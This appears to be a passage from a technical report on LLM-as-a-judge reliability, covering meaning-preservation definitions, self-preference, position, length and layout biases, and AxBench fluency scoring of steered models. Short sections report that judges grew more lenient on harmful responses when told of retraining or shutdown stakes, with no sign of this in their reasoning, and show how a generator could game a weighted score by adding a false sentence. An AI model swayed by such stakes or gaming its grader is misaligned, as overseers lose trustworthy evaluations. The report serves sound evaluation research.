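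Entailment is a stricter test than similarity. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts are equivalent if each entails the other. If the original doesn't entail the rewrite, the rewrite has added or changed something, and if the rewrite doesn't entail the original, it has dropped or changed something.

With a fact checklist, the grader lists the claims in the original and marks each as kept or dropped, then lists any claims in the rewrite that the original doesn't support. A contradicted claim counts as one dropped and one added.

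The clinic notice from the start of the report contains four facts: the clinic will close on Monday, the reason is repairs, patients with appointments should ring to rebook, and the pharmacy stays open. A careful grader might assess five rewrites like this:

| Rewrite | STS level | Entailment | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same claims | 5 | Both directions | 4 kept |
| Leaves out the repairs | 4 | Original entails rewrite | 3 kept, 1 dropped |
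| Adds that the car park stays open | 4 | Rewrite entails original | 4 kept, 1 added |
| Says the pharmacy is shut | 3 | Neither direction | 3 kept, 1 dropped, 1 added |
| Says only that the clinic has hired a nurse | 1 | Neither direction | 4 dropped, 1 added |

The STS scale gives an omission and an addition the same grade. Entailment distinguishes them, but it gives the same result for the pharmacy error and the irrelevant news about a nurse. The checklist separates all five, but it gives the reason for the closure the same weight as the pharmacy's opening hours unless someone weights the facts differently.

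The definitions also differ on hedging. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained an embedding model on the assumption that "I will go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". A graded scale can express that difference, but two-way entailment classes both the hedged and the negated sentence as not equivalent to the original.

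The right definition depends on the task. A summary has to leave things out, so the original should entail the summary but not the reverse. For a full rewrite or a translation, entailment matters in both directions. Translation graders call the preservation of meaning "adequacy".

Changing the definition in the prompt changes the scores a great deal. When Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma the STS levels, stretched to a scale of 0 to 100, its average score for passages with a negated sentence fell from 81 to 64. When the prompt had no levels, the average rose to 91. With the STS levels, nearly half of the negation pairs got exactly 66, the top of the level for texts where important information differs. But Gemma also put 75% of the conjunction swaps in the top level, for completely equivalent texts, even though a notice telling patients to bring a passport or a proof of address does not mean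 the same as one telling them to bring both.

The stricter definitions are difficult to automate. Frias tried replacing the embedding score with a model trained to recognise entailment. The model ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones about 83% of the time on one set of texts, but 53% of the time on a separately written set. The second result is barely better than guessing, although that set was small, so the margin of error is wide.

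Aksoy and colleagues tested something close to an automatic checklist. Gemma listed the facts in each passage as subject, relation and object, and a program calculated the Jaccard index of the two lists. Even identical passages averaged only 58 out of 100, because Gemma extracted different facts each time. One sentence about the christening of a ship scored 33 against itself because the ship appeared as "the half-built sloop" in one list and "Stork" in the other. An altered passage scored higher than an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

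A more promising procedure is to list the original's facts once, have a person check the list, and then ask the judge whether the rewrite supports each fact. This removes the need to match two independently written lists. The judge would still have to search separately for claims the rewrite adds, and the developer would have to check both steps against human verdicts.

### Judges on the STS benchmark

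Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, as a judge to filter paraphrases for training data. They instructed it to answer "Yes" only if two sentences meant the same, to be strict and to watch for negations. To validate the judge, they ran it on the 1,379 sentence pairs in the STS benchmark's test set and counted a pair as equivalent if its average human rating was at least 4 out of 5.

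The judge accepted 301 pairs, but people had rated 108 of these below 4, so only 64% of the accepted pairs were equivalent by this standard. It also rejected 145 equivalent pairs, which means it accepted only 57% of all equivalent pairs. Its false-positive rate was about 10% (108 of 1,041 non-equivalent pairs). Non-equivalent pairs were three times as common as equivalent ones, so even this modest error rate produced many wrong acceptances.

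Of the 108 wrongly accepted pairs, 90 were near misses, with human ratings between 3 and 4, and the other 18 were rated below 3. Even the near misses are a serious problem for a rewriting task, because a rating of 3 means that important information differs or is missing.

Pinneri and Louizos made the judge more selective by keeping only the answers it gave a high probability. At a cut-off of 98%, about 92% of the accepted pairs were equivalent, but the judge found only 6.5% of all equivalent pairs. It missed 316 equivalent pairs and accepted 2 that were not equivalent. They consider this strictness worthwhile for training data.

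Larger judges' scores agree well with human ratings overall. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested three open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters on the STS benchmark. Their rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.873 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.857 for Qwen3 32B and 0.845 for gpt-oss-20b. The average correlation fell from 0.88 for sentences of fewer than five words to 0.54 for those of 20 words or more.

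A high correlation on this benchmark does not show that a measure can catch reversals. In Frank and Afli's tests, the embedding model mxbai-embed-large-v1 reached a correlation of 0.893, higher than any of the three judges. But when Frias put an mxbai embedding model into the audited software, it did no better than chance at separating faithful rewrites from altered ones on new texts. A measure can probably get most of its correlation on the benchmark by telling related sentences from unrelated ones, which depends little on a single "not".

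Exact agreement with human scores is also harder to achieve than correlation in newer tests. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models to score how closely five answers to the same question agreed in meaning. On 100 such sets of answers, the models' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with two experts' scores but matched them exactly only 66% of the time.

### When similarity is the objective

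Copying the original is the easiest way to maximise a similarity score. In the tests by Aksoy and colleagues, Gemma gave identical passages a score of 100 more than 99% of the time under every prompt that asked it for a score directly. If a generator that rewrites text is optimised for this score, changing a word cannot improve its result and may make it worse.

Systems can be too cautious even without such a judge. *Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) found that human correctors changed the text substantially more than any of the grammar-correction systems it examined, in some cases by an order of magnitude.

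A rewriting objective therefore needs a second term for the desired change. Frank and Afli used one when they chose a model to paraphrase benchmark sentences. The average similarity score was 4.44 out of 5 for gpt-oss-20b and 4.26 for Gemma 3 27B. They also measured edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the paraphrase, divided by the length of the longer text. This was 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.81 for Gemma. They chose Gemma, which was also faster, because its paraphrases differed much more from the originals while keeping most of the meaning.

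Edit distance suits that purpose because they wanted different wording for its own sake. Most rewriting tasks have a more specific aim. Suppose the clinic wants its notice to be easier for people who know little English. The developer could use

score = w × similarity + (1 − w) × ease,

where both terms run from 0 to 1, w is the weight on similarity, and the original notice has an ease of 0. Candidate A changes only "ring" to "phone". Candidate B reads: "We are closed on Monday to fix the building. Do you have an appointment that day? Phone us and we will give you a new one. You can still use the pharmacy." With made-up scores, two weightings give these results:

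| Text | Similarity | Ease | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Candidate A | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.892 | 0.628 |
| Candidate B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.790 |

The untouched notice scores higher than both rewrites at a weight of 0.9, but candidate B scores highest by a wide margin at 0.6. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.82, which could only be found by scoring examples.

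A lower weight on similarity creates a different problem, because the generator can then raise its score by changing the meaning to make the text easier. Suppose it replaces the last sentence of candidate B with a simpler but false one, losing 0.03 of similarity and gaining 0.05 of ease. At w = 0.6, this raises the score from 0.790 to 0.792. Such changes would often be possible in a long text, where one false sentence barely lowers the similarity score.

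Making meaning a condition is safer than making it a term in the sum. The developer rejects any rewrite that drops or adds an important fact, then picks the easiest of the rest. An exact copy still passes, but its ease is 0, so any faithful improvement will beat it. This method depends heavily on the check's false-positive rate. If the check wrongly passes 10% of unfaithful rewrites, as the small Qwen judge did on the STS benchmark, and its errors are independent, at least one of 20 unfaithful drafts will pass 88% of the time.

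## Judges' preference for their own and familiar text

The 88% figure holds only if the check's errors are independent, but the same feature can mislead a judge in every draft that has it. Authorship is one such feature that researchers have studied closely. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 scored model-written summaries above human ones. Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a judge to favour text that the same model generated.

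Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat models, to test whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges also favoured some other models, so Zheng and colleagues considered the result inconclusive.

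### How three models judged their own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports a larger test using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which are all long out of date. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. Both datasets include a human summary of every article, which is one sentence in XSUM and three or four lines of highlights in CNN/Daily Mail.

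The judge then saw an article with two unlabelled summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model, and chose the one it preferred. In a separate call, it had to identify the one it had written. Panickssery and colleagues call success at this second task self-recognition, without claiming that the models have any notion of a self. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probability the judge gave to its own summary, so a score of 0.5 means no preference in the first task and no ability to recognise its own work in the second.

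| Judge | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, CNN | Recognition, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.912 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 after recognition training on XSUM | 0.898 | 0.896 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5 after recognition training on CNN | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.970 | 0.959 |
| GPT-3.5 after length training on CNN | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.188 | 0.169 |

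Without extra training, only GPT-4 strongly preferred its own summaries on both datasets. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries changed places, so it was mostly responding to position, and its scores near 0.5 don't show that it was impartial.

GPT-4's summaries may have been better, and the experiment had no human ratings to check this. Panickssery and colleagues offer indirect evidence of bias. If two judges had the same taste, and one preferred its own summaries to the other's 70% of the time, the other should prefer its own 30% of the time. For each pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so on some articles each judge preferred its own summary. This doesn't show how much of GPT-4's 0.912 is bias.

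### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the author in pairs of summaries from 500 articles. GPT-3.5's recognition score rose sharply, and its preference for its own summaries rose almost exactly as much, including on the dataset it hadn't trained on. Llama 2's results were less regular. Across all the fine-tuned models, the relationship between the two scores was close to linear.

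They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that the correlation isn't a side effect of fine-tuning. But the last row of the table suggests another explanation. After length training, GPT-3.5 gave its own CNN summaries a probability of about 0.17 when asked which it had written and 0.19 when asked which it preferred. A model that picked the longer summary whichever question it was asked would produce nearly equal scores. Recognition training could likewise have taught the model one way of choosing between "1" and "2" that it used for both questions. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove a causal link.

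A simpler experiment is more informative about authorship. The researchers labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels, so after the swap it favoured the summaries labelled as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so neither quality nor wording can explain the change. On CNN the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that labels can bias verdicts in both directions.

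Removing model names from the judge's prompt is therefore an easy precaution, but traces of authorship remain in the text itself.

### Text that the judge finds probable

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own answers, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

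They first measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Their formula is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one).

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates, 0.520, is its bias score, the highest of the eight judges. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred the answer that just gave the list, but GPT-4 chose its own, in which it first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user.

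The formula can't fully separate bias from quality, though. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. Two such voters would agree on 82% of pairs, close to the 81% agreement between people that Zheng and colleagues found when they excluded ties. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4's answer but only 50% of the votes against it, because half of the votes against it would be mistakes. The formula would therefore give the judge a bias of 0.49 even though it had no self-preference.

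Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and calculated how often judges and people chose each answer. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity (more predictable) answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference once perplexity was taken into account. The choices of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also depended more on perplexity than people's did.

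This supports the familiarity explanation for those models, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. They suspect that GPT-4's preferences had more to do with style, such as whether an answer states its assumptions first.

### Which comparison separates the explanations?

A judge may prefer its own text because the text is better, because the judge assigns it a higher probability, or because the judge recognises it. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations by holding the right factors constant.

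| Comparison | If quality explains it | If probability explains it | If recognition explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text against another model's text of equal quality | No preference | Prefers own text | Prefers own text |
| The same, with equal perplexity under the judge | No preference | No preference | Prefers own text |
| Same texts with the author labels swapped | No change | No change | Preference shifts with the label |

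It is hard to establish that two passages of fluent prose are equally good, but quality is easier to compare on tasks with a correct answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often judges preferred their own answer when it was objectively worse. In one set of results, the averages for eleven judges ranged from 39.6% to 67.6%. A judge that couldn't solve the problem and guessed would choose its own wrong answer half the time, so a rate near 50% doesn't by itself show self-preference.

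Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. The judge then compared that answer with the same reference. Self-preference is the difference:

P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks the other model's bad answer).

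On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 7B preferred its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time by the usual measure, but ordinary error accounted for all but 4.9 percentage points of this. A panel of three other models decided which answers were inferior. Across reproductions of four earlier papers, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The paper also gives a headline figure of 89.6%, but its abstract and introduction define it differently, so the individual results are a better guide.

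Some of the remaining effects were large. Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own inferior AlpacaEval answers by 22.9 points. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the difference grew with model size, from about zero for the three smallest to 9.2 points at 14 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes in favour of their own answers overall, but authorship explained more of those mistakes.

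Roytburg and colleagues' comparison rules out quality and general uncertainty as explanations, to the extent that the matching works. It doesn't separate familiarity from recognition, because a judge's own bad answer is probably more predictable to it than another model's. Separating them requires matching answers on both quality and perplexity, and neither this study nor the one by Wataoka and colleagues did both.

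### Newer judges and the other-family rule

Results on recent models are mixed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade tool calls from five models, including itself, and compared its grades with a program's. On a scale from 0 to 1, its grades for its own work averaged 0.012 above the program's, while the average differences for the other four models ranged from −0.024 to +0.034. These averages show no sign of overall self-preference, although on one of the four metrics GPT-5.4 graded its own work 0.172 too high. Grading tool calls depends less on taste than grading prose does, so the result may not apply to fluency.

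Judges also prefer their own text when grading text about images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on image captions, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges tended to score their own answers higher.

The standard correction is to use a judge from a different model family than the generator, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends. This matters most when one model both writes and grades in a revision loop. A similar problem arises when a translation metric is used both to help select outputs and to grade them. Changing only the model version may not be enough, since Qwen-based judges in the image-caption study favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of twelve combinations.

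A model's family is not always obvious. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on its own model's answers. If judges favour predictable text in general, a judge from another family will still favour text that is predictable to it, which may overlap heavily with the generator's style. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge to which a particular text is unusually predictable. This requires token probabilities, and it can't correct a preference that all the judges share.

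### Order

The order of the answers is another irrelevant feature that can also affect a verdict. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each first-turn MT-Bench question by calling GPT-3.5 twice, then showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. In 2026, *MM-JudgeBias* still found that judges of images and text differed widely in how sensitive they were to order.

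The usual correction for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgements and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. For a judge like Claude-v1, about three quarters of comparisons would have no winner. Averaging the two results or randomising the order also prevents an overall advantage for either position, but leaves random error in individual verdicts.

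Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for a judge's preferences about the text itself. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, or its own, picks the same answer in either order.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer answers by adding a reworded copy of the list, with no new information, to each of 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time (two answers). Later models still had this weakness. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges were even more vulnerable to wordy answers with the same meaning than to changes in order.

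A developer can subtract an estimated effect of length from the scores, as a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval does. The difficulty is deciding how much to subtract, because people also like some longer answers better. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, therefore estimate how much more the judge rewards a feature than people do. Their model is

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features,

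where the human score is an underlying preference that people's ratings reveal imperfectly, and the features might include length, sentiment, the number of paragraphs or the use of formatting. The procedure collects the probability of each rating the judge could give, converts these into a continuous score, and then fits a model that predicts human ratings from that score and the features. A positive γ for length means that the judge gives longer texts more credit than people do.

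If β is 1 and γ is 0.2 points per 100 words, the correction lowers the judge's score for a 400-word answer from 4.0 to 3.2 and for a 100-word answer from 3.6 to 3.4, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges on two datasets and report that it improved agreement with human ratings.

The method needs human ratings and can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. It also deducts as much for 100 words of useful explanation as for 100 words of padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction for one judge may be wrong for another.

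Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for features, including word counts and readability formulas, that track how people and GPT models rate summaries for relevance and coherence. They report that the GPT models' ratings were closer to people's when the prompt told the models to use the features that track human ratings. That could help with ordinary summaries, but a generator can easily exploit a readability formula by writing shorter sentences.

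### Layout

Blank lines and extra spaces shouldn't affect a judge of wording or meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at the research organisation RAND that tests whether they do. The software changes only the spacing or indentation of a text and checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. It also tests paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and repeated grading of the same text.

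The evaluation covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Llama 4 model and recent Claude models on four benchmarks. No judge was reliable on all four. The judges did worse on student essays, graded from 1 to 6, than on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes reduced the judges' reliability more than paraphrases did.

These are early results. Each test on the essays used ten samples, so even the lowest paraphrase result, 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. The measure also counted a grade of 4 instead of 5 as a complete failure. The judges' average error on the essays was between 0.23 and 0.48 points, so many of the failures were probably small.

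A program can standardise spacing and indentation before the judge evaluates the text, which should eliminate this error with almost no effort. Headings, bullet points and bold type can help readers, so removing them from every text would hide a real difference in quality. A feature-based correction suits them better.

### Consequences stated in the prompt

The biases above all involve the text or its presentation. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept the texts fixed and changed only the prompt's description of the consequences of the judge's verdict. Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B marked 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. A neutral prompt mentioned no consequences. Three other prompts each included one: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or high-scoring models would go to millions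 of users.

The largest effect was on subtly harmful responses to prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of these responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, but 23.3% when the prompt included a statement that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected that statement to make judges stricter.

They describe the leniency as consistent, but their full results are less uniform. Across the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, there were 46 shifts towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 cases of no change. All three judges became more lenient on average under every statement on HarmBench, but only DeepSeek-V3 did so on WildGuard. The judges were marking safety, so the size of any effect on fluency or coherence scores is unknown.

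Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. A bias that leaves no trace in the reasoning would be hard to monitor. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in thousands of explanations about dangerous requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

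The correction is to omit any mention of consequences from the judge's prompt. The judge might still infer them from the task, and omitting them doesn't make its verdicts accurate. Under the neutral prompt, the same DeepSeek-R1 model marked only 73.5% of HarmBench's overtly harmful responses as unsafe.

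## AxBench: fluency scores for models whose behaviour has been altered

Most of the text that judges graded in the studies so far came from models working normally, and most of it was readable. Researchers who alter a model's behaviour from the inside often get badly broken text. They use a judge's fluency or coherence score to detect this, and to help decide how strongly to alter the model or which of its answers to count.

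### Pushing a model towards a concept

As a language model writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, a researcher changes these numbers during writing. The first step is to find a direction that goes with a concept, such as carrots. A common method takes the average activations on texts about carrots and subtracts the average on other texts. The result is a vector, a list of numbers of the same length as the activations, and the software adds it as the model writes:

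new activations = original activations + strength × vector.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the researcher can adjust its strength. If a model is steered towards carrots, for example, the text may hardly change at a low strength, but at a higher one carrots appear in answers to unrelated questions. If the strength goes up further, the text eventually breaks down. In tests by Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), reported in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a small model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

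The damage has at least two causes. Strong steering pushes the activations away from their normal values. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vector can also contain more than the concept. If most of the carrot texts were recipes, for example, the vector would probably push the model towards recipes too.

### Three scores and a harmonic mean

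Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for comparing steering with simpler methods, such as telling the model in its prompt to mention the concept. The altered model answers general instructions, and GPT-4o-mini judges each answer in three separate calls. Each score is 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score is for how clearly the text expresses the target concept.
- The instruction score is for how well it addresses the instruction.
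- The fluency score is for how well it reads. In a later version of the scale, 0 means not fluent, 1 means noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 means at most minor problems.

The fluency score is necessary because broken text can still get a high concept score. Macocco and colleagues adapted the three scores for their study and found that some models just repeated the target concept and still got high concept scores. A researcher who looked only at the concept score would keep increasing the strength of the intervention.

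AxBench combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

composite = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any score is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary mean of 1.33, which looks respectable, but their composite is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Perfect concept and instruction scores therefore can't make up for unreadable text.

Under this formula, when concept and instruction both score 2, a drop in fluency from 2 to 1 lowers the composite by 0.5 points, while a drop from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1.5 points. Confusing awkward text with unreadable text therefore changes the composite three times as much as confusing awkward text with good text. The composite also gives the same score to a fluent text with a weak trace of the concept (1, 2, 2) and an awkward text full of it (2, 2, 1).

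AxBench calculates the composite for each answer before averaging. If half the answers score 2, 2, 0 and the other half 0, 2, 2, the average composite is 0, because no answer is both fluent and about the concept. Averaging each score first would give 1, 2 and 1, and a composite of 1.2.

A fluent answer can still get a low composite score. Xenos and colleagues report an average of 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B without steering, because an ordinary answer rarely mentions the target concept. Prompting the same model to include the concept raised the average to 0.97. Wu and colleagues had also found that prompting beat every steering method they tested.

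### Choosing the strength

The composite is also an optimisation target, because researchers use it to choose the steering strength. With made-up scores for one answer at four strengths, the choice might look like this:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

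The low strength gets the highest composite. But if a lenient judge gave the third text 2 for fluency, its composite would also be 1.5. If the judge were lenient about the instruction too, the high strength would win easily. Maximising the composite therefore tends to select the strongest steering that the judge still scores well.

Luck can also affect the choice. Suppose 20 strengths are equally good, and each measured average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the 20 averages is expected to be about 0.37 points too high. Reporting that average as the method's score would give steering an unfair advantage over prompting, which has no strength to choose.

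*AxBench* avoids this by choosing the strength with the best composite on five instructions for each concept and reporting the composite on five others. Using new instructions removes the advantage of a lucky sample, but the same judge grades both sets, so if it consistently overrates a certain kind of awkward text, it will do so in both.

Other studies choose the steering strength differently. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and repeatedly split the instructions into one set for choosing the strength and another for reporting results. They were testing sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of candidate features. AxBench had found sparse autoencoders uncompetitive for steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose the features, their results were close to those of a light form of fine-tuning,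 though still behind prompting. They write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but it chose one for each concept.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose the steering strength on the same English prompts they used for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they chose one strength per method from an average over all its concepts, and chance affects an average over thousands of answers much less than an average over five.

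### Agreement with people on steered text

Comparing a judge's scores with a person's on a small number of texts leaves a lot of uncertainty about how well they agree. If the scores correlate at 0.6 on 30 texts, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.31 to 0.79, which covers both poor judges and good ones.

Macocco and colleagues checked their judge, the open model OLMo 2 32B, on a much larger sample. They rated 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced each one, and compared their scores with the judge's. They measured agreement using a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The table shows the agreement for the texts they list.

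| Score | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

The judge and the raters gave the same fluency score on 85% of texts and the same concept score on 84%, and their fluency scores were rarely two points apart. Fluency still has the lower kappa, which implies that chance agreement was higher for fluency, as happens when most texts get the same score. Many of the texts on which the judge's fluency scores were close to the raters' were easy to score.

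In 176 of the 371 disagreements about instruction following, the human rater gave 1 and the judge gave 2, often because the text just elaborated on the wording of the prompt. For example, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", the model defined the word "belief" instead of explaining one. The judge accepted this as a direct response, while the human raters considered it a weak one. Apart from such cases, agreement was close to that for the other two scores. The judge gave 72% of all texts the top instruction score.

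On a shared set of 30 texts, the raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.82 across the criteria. That is higher than the judge's kappa with them on any of the three scores in the table. But the raters were the study's authors, who had probably discussed what the criteria meant, so they may have agreed with each other more than outsiders would.

A judge can also be good enough to rank methods without being reliable on single texts. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 texts. Ranking the steering methods by the people's composite scores gave the same order as ranking them by the scores of the judge, Qwen2.5 32B. Matching a ranking is easier than agreeing on each text, because averaging over many texts cancels much of the random error. This test suits the main purpose of AxBench, which is to compare methods, but it is weaker support for choosing a steering strength from five answers.

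None of this shows that the judge distinguishes the three criteria, which earlier judges had trouble doing on summaries. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) offers some evidence that a newer judge can. Fifteen people rated the quality of the analogies in 90 sets of texts and concepts, using the same instructions as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Their ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy score as with its fluency or instruction score. The correlations would have been similar if the judge had given one general grade for all three criteria. Because the people didn't rate fluency, the result supports the analogy score more than the fluency score.

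### What steering costs in fluency

Macocco and colleagues used the three scores to compare prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on 60 concepts. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each had a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Each model wrote 1,000 continuations of general prompts, such as "Tell a story", for every combination of method and concept.

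On the base models, the steering methods that introduced the concept also considerably lowered fluency and instruction following. Much of the lost fluency came from repetition. CAA, which adds the difference between average activations, had the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more clearly about the concept.

On the instruction-tuned models, fluency stayed near the maximum of 2, but concept scores were barely higher than without steering, and most of the texts were indistinguishable from ordinary output. High fluency after an intervention can mean that the intervention had little effect, which is a good reason to read the concept and fluency scores together. Steering worked better for removing something, as all three methods reduced toxic language more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

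These results apply to fairly small models and a few steering methods. Xenos and colleagues found that some steering methods clearly affected instruction-tuned models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, so instruction tuning evidently doesn't prevent steering in general. Their own method, which projects the steering vector onto directions specific to the concept, raised Llama 3.1 8B's AxBench composite from 0.16 to 0.78. Prompting still scored higher, at 0.97.

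### Perplexity and repeated words

Judge calls are expensive at this scale, so Macocco and colleagues looked for cheaper measures that gave similar results. They tried perplexity, the usual choice in steering research, and calculated it with a separate model because steering changes the probabilities that the steered model assigns. Perplexity's rank correlation with the judge's fluency score was 0.

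The carrot text helps explain why, since repetition lowers perplexity, as it did in the Wikipedia passages with repeated endings. If the first copy of the sentence has a perplexity of 20 and the next nine each have a perplexity of 1.1, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 1.5, lower than that of nearly any normal prose.

Fluent writing can have relatively high perplexity when it is hard to predict. For example, a fine-tuned model asked to describe a sound, with socks as the target concept, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Low perplexity can therefore mean fluent or repetitive text, and high perplexity can mean broken or original text. These effects apparently cancelled out across all the methods.

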